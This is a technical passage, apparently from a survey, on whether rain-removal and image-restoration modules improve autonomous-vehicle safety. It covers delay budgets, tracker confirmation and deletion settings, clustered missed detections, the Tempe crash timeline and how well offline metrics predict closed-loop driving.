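| Net effect, retrained detector | +0.8 | −2.4 |
| Longest delay that a 4-point gain can justify | 29 ms | 14 ms |

The rain remover is worth its delay at both speeds with a frozen detector, but with a retrained one it is barely worth it at 25 km/h and does harm at 50 km/h. The limit on delay tightens as speed rises. Cars in autonomous racing approach 80 m/s and cover nearly 8 m in 100 ms, according to *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026).

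Prediction reduces the loss caused by delay. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the plain detector lost 6.3 points when the speed doubled, while the predicting one lost only 2.8. If prediction reduced the 6.4-point loss in the table by the same proportion, the loss would be 2.8 points, and the retrained pipeline would gain from the rain remover at 50 km/h too. Prediction can update an old box, but as Sen and colleagues point out, extrapolating boxes can't recover an object that the detector missed. This favours accepting some delay to find more pedestrians.

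Streaming AP also exaggerates the effect of delay for the hazard in the example. A pedestrian straight ahead at 40 m looks less than 1% larger after 23 ms, so her box remains almost right. For braking, the delay uses up 0.32 m of the 17 m in which the car has to confirm her. If the rain remover lets the tracker confirm her one frame sooner, it saves more time than the 23 ms it adds. An engineer should do both calculations, since outdated boxes do matter for people crossing from the side and when the car is turning.

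The balance also varies between scenes. Sela and colleagues compared detectors of different sizes by their effect on a tracking score. Slow, accurate models did best in scenes that were hard to see but had little movement, such as those with sun glare, drops on the camera or cars standing at a junction. Fast models did best in simple scenes with rapid movement, such as turns. On one driving dataset, choosing the best detector for every second of video would have raised the tracking score from 25.1 to 31.2. Their method, which chose detectors using features such as the car's speed and the movement of the boxes, improved the score by 7.4% over a fixed choice. A car could use similar rules to switch its rain remover on and off, and speed is much easier to measure than the benefit of restoring a particular frame.

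*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving network that can change its image resolution to trade accuracy for speed. A restorer could do the same, although a distant pedestrian may disappear at low resolution.

### Reported running times

Published running times for restorers range from a few milliseconds to several seconds, but they were measured with different image sizes, hardware and amounts of work. The table includes a step that removes glare from water. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) used this step on a small self-driving boat that collects floating waste. The other figures come from the rain-removal study by Jiang and colleagues and the vandalized-camera study by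 Choudhry and Das.

| Restorer | Image size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVIVE, with its fastest repairs | Driving frames | Apple Silicon | 22.7 ms |
| LaMa, repair only | Driving frames | Apple Silicon | 170 ms |
| Stable Diffusion, repair only | Driving frames | Apple Silicon | 8,610 ms |
| PW-FNet, small version | 512 × 512 | Probably an RTX 3090 | 55.7 ms |
| NeRD-Rain | 512 × 512 | Probably an RTX 3090 | 418.8 ms |
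| PW-FNet, small version | 1024 × 1024 | Probably an RTX 3090 | 39 ms |
| Restormer | 1024 × 1024 | Probably an RTX 3090 | 1,145 ms |
| Glare removal on the boat | 2448 × 2048 | Jetson Xavier | 180 ms |

REVIVE's 22.7 ms fits within a 33 ms frame interval, as Choudhry and Das note. But the detector took another 145.1 ms on the same machine, so the whole pipeline ran at only six frames per second. Repair takes 2.2 ms of the 22.7, and the rest is spent finding and classifying the damage and checking the result. The 2.2 ms figure is for the median filter and pixel replacement, neither of which is practical for a moving car. With LaMa, the same steps would take about 190 ms.

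The PW-FNet figures look contradictory because the small version appears to be faster on an image with four times as many pixels. The 55.7 ms probably includes the detector. The same comparison lists 22.7 ms for rainy images with no rain removal, which would leave 33 ms for PW-FNet. A 1920 by 1080 frame has about twice as many pixels as the 1024 by 1024 image, so if time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the small PW-FNet would need nearly 80 ms per frame. That would be more than twice the time between camera frames, even though PW-FNet is one of the fastest rain removers in the comparison.

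Desktop figures can't simply be scaled to a vehicle's computer. An RTX 3090 can draw about 350 W, whereas the Jetson AGX Xavier on the boat is designed for 10 to 30 W. The desktop card also moves data to and from memory about seven times as fast. Memory speed matters especially for restorers, because they output every pixel and do much of their work on large arrays, while a detector soon shrinks the image. Some restorers also need a lot of memory. DRSformer, another network in the rain-removal comparison, used 19.5 GB for a 512 by 512 image.

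Restoration time also depends on the software. On the boat, removing glare took 180 ms of a 248 ms pipeline, while the neural network that detected the waste took 42.5 ms. Glare removal is a fixed calculation that needs no neural network, but it ran in Python, whereas the detector ran on the graphics processor in a version optimized for that hardware. A network that depends on unusual operations, such as PW-FNet's Fourier transforms, may lose much of its speed on a chip built for other kinds of network. Converting a restorer to lower-precision numbers can make it faster, but it also changes the output, so the engineer has to repeat the detection tests with the converted version.

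### Delays that vary

A mean running time can hide the delays that matter for safety. In the least loaded test by Jo and colleagues, one detector took 23.5 ms on average but 69 ms at worst, more than two frame intervals. Sen and colleagues measured a mean of 29.9 ms for one event-camera detector, but at least a tenth of its runs took 37 ms or longer. The longest delay in a test is a lower limit on the worst case, because a longer test might have produced a longer delay.

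Heat is one cause of slower processing. On the computer that Jo and colleagues used, processing speed fell to 70% of normal at 90 °C and to as little as half at 100 °C. At 70%, the 23 ms rain remover would take 33 ms, which is the whole frame interval. At half speed it would take 46 ms, and the pipeline would skip frames even with two processors.

Other software running on the same processor can also lengthen the delay. In the test with several models on one graphics card, the mean delay rose from 24 to 63 ms and the longest from 66 to 124 ms. A car's computer also has to find lanes, read traffic lights and track objects. An engineer who times the rain remover on an otherwise idle computer will therefore get too low a figure, and will also miss how much the rain remover slows down everything else.

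If a later step combines camera and LiDAR data, a slow restorer can delay both. The software can either hold the LiDAR data until the restored image is ready or combine data from different moments.

A time limit can cap the rare long delays. If the restored frame isn't ready within, say, 30 ms, the software could send the raw frame to the detector instead. The detector then has to work with both raw and restored frames, and the engineer has to test it on both.

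To handle delay on the boat, Batista and colleagues ran the pipeline only twice per second, although it could run four times, so that occasional slow frames would not form a queue. They also kept the camera's original timestamp on every detection. The boat used it to calculate where the waste lay at the time of capture, then corrected for its own movement since. This correction assumes that the target stays still, so for a walking pedestrian it would remove only the error from the car's own motion. A restorer in a car should also preserve the timestamp. If it labelled the image with its finishing time instead, then at 50 km/h the tracker would place a pedestrian ahead of the car 0.32 m too far away.

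### When cleaning saves time

Removing noise can also make later steps faster. In the LiDAR-sharing study by Teufel and colleagues, the receiving car had fewer voxels to process when the other cars filtered their data before sending it. In snow, this cut its network's run time from 67.4 ms to 63.1 ms, or by 6.2%. The reduction was 4.0% in dense fog and less than 2% in rain and light fog.

These times come from an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and both include the receiving car's own filter, so they don't show whether filtering saves more time than it takes. The sending cars must also finish filtering before they transmit, which makes the shared data older.

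A camera restorer outputs as many pixels as it receives, so the detector does as much work on a restored frame as on a rainy one.

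## How detection errors become driving errors

A planner normally acts on tracks, which the tracker builds by joining detections from successive frames. The tracker can bridge a short gap in a pedestrian's detections with no effect on driving, but a slightly longer gap can remove the pedestrian from the planner's input.

### From detections to tracks

A track holds an estimate of one object's position and velocity. When a new frame arrives, a typical tracker, based on a method called the Kalman filter, first predicts where each object should be by now:

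predicted position = last position + velocity · Δt

It then matches the new detections to the predictions, usually by overlap or distance, and moves each estimate part of the way towards its detection:

new position = predicted position + K · (detected position − predicted position)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when detections are noisy. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way. If no detection matches a track, the tracker can continue with the prediction alone, which engineers call coasting.

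A detection that matches no track could be a new pedestrian or a false alarm, so the tracker waits for further detections before it confirms a track, and it deletes a track after too many misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) list typical settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, confirms a track after 4 consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after 6 consecutive frames without one. An older version of Autoware uses 3 and 5 frames, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40.

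With Apollo's settings, a tracker running at 30 frames per second confirms a pedestrian's track 0.1 s after the first detection and drops it after 0.2 s of missed detections. The research tracker would keep the track for 1.3 s, but it would keep a false track just as long. All these settings are specified in frames, so a rain remover that halves the number of results per second doubles the confirmation time.

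The planner projects each confirmed track forward and checks whether it crosses the car's path. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 m ahead and 3 m to the side of the path, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. She steps into the path after 2 s and the car reaches that point after 2.9 s, so the car should brake. If the track is new and has no velocity yet, the planner may treat her as standing beside the road and carry on. When a gap in detections deletes her track, the delay therefore lasts longer than the gap, because the tracker has to confirm her again and estimate her velocity from scratch.

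### The same miss rate in two patterns

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the chance is 0.1 · 0.8⁴, or about 0.04. That is about 4,000 times as high, although recall is 90% in both cases.

The car in the running example has 36 frames in which to confirm the pedestrian, so a run of misses could begin at many points. Under the Autoware setting, five misses in a row are enough to delete a track. The last column of the table gives the probability of at least one such run in the 36 frames.

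| Pattern of misses | Frames missed | Five given frames all missed | A run of five or more in 36 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.0003 | 0.8% |
| Independent | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.03% |
| Clustered | 10% | 0.04 | 27% |

It is more realistic to assume that missed detections cluster in time than that they occur independently. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a distant black car that absorbs the LiDAR's pulses in one scan will probably absorb them in the next.

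Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how missed detections affect driving. They ran Apollo's planner in a simulator and replaced its perception with a model that randomly switched between detecting and missing the car ahead. They varied the overall detection rate and the average time spent in a state, up to 10 s. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the misses had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each miss was short enough.

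Most trackers handle long gaps in detections badly. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave six open-source trackers and one of their own the same LiDAR detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot. After 1.0 s without detections, the best tracker still had the pedestrian in the right place under the same identity in 45.4% of cases. The researchers' own tracker managed 37.0%, and the other five less than 1%. All seven had similar scores on a standard overall tracking metric, from 24.3% to 29.7%.

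These failures depend partly on the trackers' settings. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tuned the trackers for the overall score and lengthened coasting only until that score began to fall. A car maker could allow longer coasting and accept more tracks of people who are no longer there.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports how gaps in detection affected braking in simulated motorway driving. When the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s, the controller treated it as a new object on its return. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The exact percentage is uncertain because the paper's baseline figures are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking was set to start when a collision was less than 1.2 s away, yet it occurred in 6% of baseline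 runs, although the time to collision in the baseline runs apparently never fell below 1.6 s.

### How a restorer can change the pattern

The restoration studies in the earlier sections scored each frame separately, so they don't show whether restorers lengthen runs of missed detections, though the way restorers work gives some reason to expect that they do.

Moving rain streaks tend to cause scattered misses, but a restorer that removes a distant pedestrian along with the streaks will probably keep removing her until she is larger in the image. If a rain remover cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10% but turns independent misses into clustered ones, recall improves and AP probably does too. However, by the figures in the table, the chance of a run of misses long enough to delete a track rises from 0.8% to 27%.

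Restoration can also break up a run of missed detections. If a drop on the windscreen hides the pedestrian for 15 frames in a row, a restorer that recovers her in every third frame would leave her undetected for at most two frames in a row.

A restorer can also cause flicker, in which a detection switches on and off or keeps changing its class. This is likely when restoration brings the detector's confidence close to the threshold, so that tiny differences between frames determine whether a pedestrian is detected. Restorers with very realistic output are a particular risk because they tend to be more sensitive to small changes in their input. Selective restoration can add flicker if it alternates between raw and restored frames.

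Flicker can stop a track from ever forming. A detector that misses every fourth frame has a recall of 75%, but it never produces the four consecutive detections that Apollo's setting requires. If the misses were independent, a detector with the same recall would take about nine frames on average to produce four detections in a row. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision in which Apollo's detection of pedestrians was unstable until about half a second before the car hit one of them. Vassilev and colleagues recorded unstable detection of stop signs from a real car.

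Artefacts that persist from frame to frame cause false tracks. If the restorer draws a false pedestrian in the same place in ten consecutive frames, the tracker will confirm it as a real object.

### Altered stop signs that the car still obeyed

A detector can miss an object in most frames without affecting driving. Wang and colleagues studied three published methods for designing printed patches that hide a stop sign from a detector. They made full-size signs with the patches, filmed them at distances from 45 m to 4 m, and ran four detectors on the video. They calculated how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

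They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and conventional steering and speed controllers. The table's miss rates for all distances are plain averages over the nine ranges. For the patched signs, these averages match the attack success rates in the paper.

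| Detector and patch | Unaltered sign missed, all distances | Patched sign missed, all distances | Patched sign missed, 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 9.6% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 12.7% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The car never drove past the stop line. In every run, the tracker was tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph that distance is about 15 m, and YOLO v3 still detected the SIB-patched sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 m. The patches worked best at long range, where the car still had room to detect the sign and stop.

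The 71.2% also overstates the patch's effect. YOLO v2 could not detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, so its average miss rate without a patch was already 66.4%. An overall AP for the rain remover can mislead in the same way because it also pools all distances.

Some features of the experiment favoured the car. Detections were deleted independently, whereas a real patch could cause long runs of misses, since a patch that fools the detector in one frame may well fool it in the next. The result also depended on strong brakes. In a later test at 35 mph, with braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the FTE patch for YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. A published shirt pattern that hides its wearer from the detector led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs.

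When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches to account for the tracker and braking distance, the car ran the stop line in about 70% of trials.

### A pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before impact

In the stop-sign tests, the driving was correct despite poor detection. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, even though its sensors had first detected her when she was about 107 m away. The car, run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software computed, and the table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

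| Time before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Static |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
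| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. If the woman's new class was "other", the software predicted that she would stay where she was. If it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software soon predicted that she would travel along her current lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 s before impact.

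By then it was too late to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 s before the point of impact. At that moment the software still predicted that she would move along the next lane.

The software also delayed braking for one second after it recognized the emergency. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact and was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

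According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the automated system. It lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. But the new version also accounted for people crossing mid-block and no longer delayed emergency braking, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

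In an experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian crossed the road in front of Apollo. The perception model detected her in every frame, so recall was always 100%, but in each frame there was a set probability that the tracker would treat her as a new pedestrian. Safety got worse as that probability rose. As it approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate her velocity and did not brake. Random errors in her position had little effect on safety.

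A restorer that alters a pedestrian's outline from one frame to the next could make the perception system keep changing the pedestrian's class, as happened in the Tempe crash. The road there was dry, so rain removal would not have helped.

### Measures to record

An engineer can measure these patterns by running the tracker on the recordings already used for AP, once without the rain remover and once with it. The measurements should cover pedestrians in or about to enter the car's path, while they are within the required detection window (40 m to 23 m in the example). Errors about other road users can matter far less. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding or inventing the first of three cars on a side street multiplied the odds of an accident by about six, while doing the same with the third car lowered those odds.

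The longest run of misses, which the tracking benchmark of *nuScenes* (2019) calls longest gap duration, can be compared directly with the tracker's deletion limit. A limit of six frames corresponds to 2.8 m of travel at 50 km/h. Averaging the longest run over pedestrians can hide the dangerous cases, so the share of encounters that exceed the limit is more useful. If nine pedestrians each have a longest run of 1 frame and a tenth has a run of 30, the average is 3.9 frames, which is below the limit even though one encounter in ten exceeds it.

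**Time to a confirmed track** depends on when the clock starts and stops. *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (2026) measures from the first detection to the start of the track. This is a fair test of a tracker, but if the rain remover erases a pedestrian for her first 20 frames, those frames don't count. The nuScenes version starts when the labelled object first appears, which suits a test of the rain remover better. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados count a track as established only if correct output under one identity continues for a full second. The whole window in the example lasts 1.2 s, so the engineer would need a shorter period there.

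A simple measure of **flicker within the braking distance** counts how many times per second the pedestrian switches between detected and missed, changes class or receives a new identity. The Tempe timeline would have stood out for its class changes alone. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) instead reports the average length of unbroken tracking, in seconds. That average leaves out any pedestrian the tracker never finds, so it can't replace measuring the longest run of misses.

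The length of a run still doesn't show how dangerous it is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each run of misses into the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any point during it. For an object that isn't moving along the road, the braking needed at distance R is

a = v² / (2 · (R − v·t))

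where v is the car's speed and t the delay before the brakes act. With the example's speed and half-second delay, this gives 2.9 m/s² at 40 m, 4.2 m/s² at 30 m and 6 m/s² at 23 m. At 15 m it gives 12 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit. Ten missed frames at the start of the window are therefore much less serious than ten at the end.

For false detections, Kaul and colleagues calculate the total speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. One false detection, tracked for 19 s, would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). On two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. In one example, a detector missed a car directly ahead for about 16 s. The braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s² while the gap was closing, then fell to zero as both cars slowed to a stop. Kaul and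 colleagues offer the scores for finding the recordings that most need examination, and say the scores don't replace closed-loop tests.

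## Testing the whole vehicle

The measures in the last section come from open-loop tests on recordings. Testing whether the car would have hit a pedestrian requires letting the pipeline control a car, simulated or real.

### Four kinds of test

Engineers can work through four kinds of test, roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Test | What it can show about the rain remover | What it leaves out |
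|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Changes in detections, tracks or planned steering on many real frames | The effect of each output on later frames |
| Closed-loop simulation | Collisions and needless braking, in scenes too dangerous to stage | Real camera images, tyres and brakes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: recorded data replayed on the car's own computer | Running time and skipped frames | Any effect on driving |
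| Vehicle-in-the-loop: live sensor data altered while the real car drives | Driving with the real sensors, computer and brakes | A wet road, and most dangerous events |

*Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) describes a test of the first kind. A network predicted the steering angle from rainy, clear and derained images, and the derained images gave nearly the same angles as the clear ones. Comparing steering angles is more informative than PSNR, but every frame starts from the recorded car's position in the lane, so steering errors never build up. At 50 km/h, a car pointing 1 degree off course drifts sideways by 24 cm every second.

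In a simulator, errors can build up as the vehicle drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings of real streets into scenes that a driving system can steer through, and *GSRAIN* (2026) adds rain at three intensities to scenes rebuilt from real driving data. An engineer could pass the rainy images through a rain remover before they reach the driving system. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a library of 70 test items with 20 kinds of sensor corruption. In its scenario of a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road, simulated rain cut a camera detector's score from 0.88 to 0.31, while a LiDAR detector scored 0.62 in the rain. A rain remover would have much room to improve the camera detector's score, but a car that also used LiDAR might already be safe without one.

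### Failures that simulation hid or invented

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in less realistic settings. They use "vehicle-in-the-loop" for a real car whose sensor data comes entirely from a simulator. They use "mixed reality" when the simulator adds only selected objects to real sensor data, which is closer to what the table above means by vehicle-in-the-loop. The next table gives the number of failed runs.

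| Driving system and track | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation produced failures in the first row that did not occur in the real runs, and it missed real failures in the other two rows. When the researchers gave the LiDAR system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs, so its failures came from perception. The simulator's sensor data was too clean to reproduce them.

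A restorer makes this problem worse because it is another network whose behaviour depends on how its input looks. A rain remover trained on photographs may treat a rendered street differently from a real one. A single run can also be misleading. One set-up failed in 4 of 8 identical runs, so a single run would have been about as likely to pass as to fail.

### An image-repair module in a simulated race

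Closed-loop tests of restoration modules are rare. *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing* (Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests image-repair networks placed in front of a camera-based controller in a racing simulator. The table gives the typical distance from the centre line in metres (root mean square, lower is better). The repair networks and the retrained controller were not trained on fog or snow.

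| Set-up | Clean | Dark | Salt-and-pepper noise | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 1.55 | 3.06 | 1.57 | 2.26 | 1.14 | 2.12 |
| With ordinary repair | 1.61 | 1.50 | 2.56 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| With repair trained on the controller's output | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.83 |
| Retrained controller, no repair | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 2.34 | 2.25 |

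Ordinary repair cut the error in rain by more than a third. But it raised the error by 63% with salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the image and had hardly affected the original controller. A repair network whose training also penalized changes in the controller's commands performed best. It outperformed retraining, most clearly in the unfamiliar fog. In the detection studies described earlier, by contrast, retraining usually performed better than repair.

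The table has no error bars. It also shows the original controller following the centre line better in fog than in clean conditions, which is hard to believe and suggests that differences of a few tenths of a metre can arise for reasons unrelated to the images.

### Seventy-two perturbations on one real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) is the largest comparison of these kinds of test. The study applied 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations, most from the suites described earlier, to two driving systems on a Volkswagen Passat. One system uses a network to map camera images directly to steering. The other groups LiDAR points into obstacles, then plans a path around them.

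The researchers started with a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. For the camera system, they measured how much each perturbation changed the predicted steering. For the LiDAR system, they measured the share of original detections that remained and how far those moved.

Next they replayed recorded data on the car's own computer. A perturbation had to run within 33 ms per image or 200 ms per point cloud, the intervals at which the data arrives. Five camera perturbations and eleven LiDAR ones were too slow. The simulated rain streaks took 40 ms per image on average and the fog 288 ms, so neither was used in the road tests. Two detailed snow simulations took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. So the researchers also wrote simple versions of rain, fog and snow that delete each LiDAR point with a probability that grows with its distance and add false points near the car.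 These took less than 4 ms.

The road tests took place at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. The car drove with each perturbation at its highest severity and, if it failed, again at lower ones. In the published results, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations caused at least one failure. The table compares four perturbations, with offline results averaged over all severities.

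| Perturbation | Offline result | Road result at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, camera | Mean squared steering error of 0.23 | Failed by oversteering, as it did at the next two levels |
| Raindrops, camera | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route |
| Uniform noise, LiDAR | Kept 94% of detections | Collided after 10% of the route |
| Loss of point density, LiDAR | Kept 74% of detections | Completed the route |

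LiDAR noise was the greater concern for the whole vehicle, even though loss of density affected detections more in the offline tests. At least 90% of detections remained at every severity of noise, while as few as 65% remained with the loss of density. Noise also shifted detections by at most 0.11 m, compared with up to 0.44 m for loss of density.

The likely explanation is the pattern of misses over time. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw the system lose parked cars and detect them again a few frames later, which could keep the planner from settling on a path. Even in the completed runs with LiDAR noise, the system detected 94% of the vehicles within 5 m, so a high average detection rate did not protect the car. But chance may also have played a part. Under a different version of density loss, the system kept 97% of its detections, yet the car collided at two of the three severities.

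Across all the settings that could be compared, offline error had only a moderate rank correlation with failure on the road. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Offline measure | Correlation with failure on the road | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, steering error | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.64 |
| LiDAR, share of detections lost | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
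| LiDAR, position error | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.43 |

The five worst camera settings offline and the five worst on the road had none in common. For LiDAR, two of the five matched. This small overlap is weaker evidence against offline testing than it seems, because the car apparently drove each setting only once, judging by the test totals, so each setting either passed or failed. About 36 camera settings failed and tied for worst, so any choice of five among them is partly arbitrary. Single runs also lower the correlations, because some outcomes are due to chance. The sharp contrast in the table of four perturbations is also based on individual drives.

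### Retraining for real mud, glare and drops

The same researchers then retrained the camera system on its original images plus one perturbed copy of each, and drove both versions three times in each of several real conditions.

| Condition | Original system, runs completed | Retrained system, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
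| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original system completed 1 of 12 runs and the retrained system completed all 12. Even with so few runs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the retrained system had additional training, and it also followed the route slightly better in normal conditions. Giving the original system the same amount of extra training on clean images would show how much of the benefit came from the perturbations.

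Real raindrops stopped the original system in all three runs, although it had completed its route with the strongest artificial drops. The routes differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the artificial drops were too mild. A rain remover that passed a vehicle-in-the-loop test with artificial drops could still fail with real ones.

These results all come from one car on one street, where the camera system had also been trained. The route had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The results are evidence about how well offline tests predict driving, and about retraining. Lambertenghi and colleagues didn't test a restoration module, so their results don't show whether one would have prevented any of the failed runs.

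### Which offline scores predict driving

Road tests are too slow for comparing dozens of candidate modules, so engineers need an offline score to identify the promising ones. Image scores have been unreliable for this purpose. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) compared 13 scores for evaluating networks that make simulated images look real, and found that they did not consistently match the behaviour of vehicle detectors and lane-keeping models.

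Detection scores are better predictors of driving performance. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight designs of LiDAR detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and tested all 16 versions in the same simulated car. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km with each detector. Each detector received a driving score that combined the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

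AP correlated at 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign). The nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed, reached 0.85 and 0.91. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in AP, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. This supports scoring the rain remover on pedestrians within the range that matters for braking. The offline scores took about four minutes to compute, compared with three days of simulated driving for each detector.

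These correlations look much stronger than those from the Passat, but several features of the experiment favoured high correlations. Each detector drove 54 km, so luck largely averaged out, and all 16 detectors fed the same planner. The offline scores also came from logs of the same drives as the collision counts, whereas a normal offline test uses a separate recording. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval for AP's correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.5 to 0.93, and the two versions of each design are hardly independent, so the nuScenes score's higher correlation could be chance.

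The researchers also varied different things. Schreier and colleagues compared detectors of different quality, while the Passat tests compared different kinds of damage to one system's input. Swapping one rain remover for another partly resembles both comparisons, because it changes both the number of misses and their pattern. The correlation for restorers could therefore lie anywhere between the two results.

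A more recent kind of score simulates the planned path. The planner produces a path for a recorded scene, and software moves the car along it for 4 seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the PDM score, used by the NAVSIM benchmark, the result is

PDM score = N · D · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

N penalizes collisions for which the car is at fault, and D penalizes leaving the drivable area. T measures the time left before a possible collision, P measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort.

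Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published PDM scores with driving scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated closed-loop routes. For the eight driving systems with complete data, the rank correlation was 0.90. For seven systems, the older measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which is not statistically significant. (The seven published pairs of values actually give −0.14.)

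With only eight systems, an approximate 95% interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The interval for path error, based on seven systems, includes strong correlations in either direction, so path error could still be useful. The same system's closed-loop score can also vary by about 5 points between runs, and many of the published scores come from single runs.

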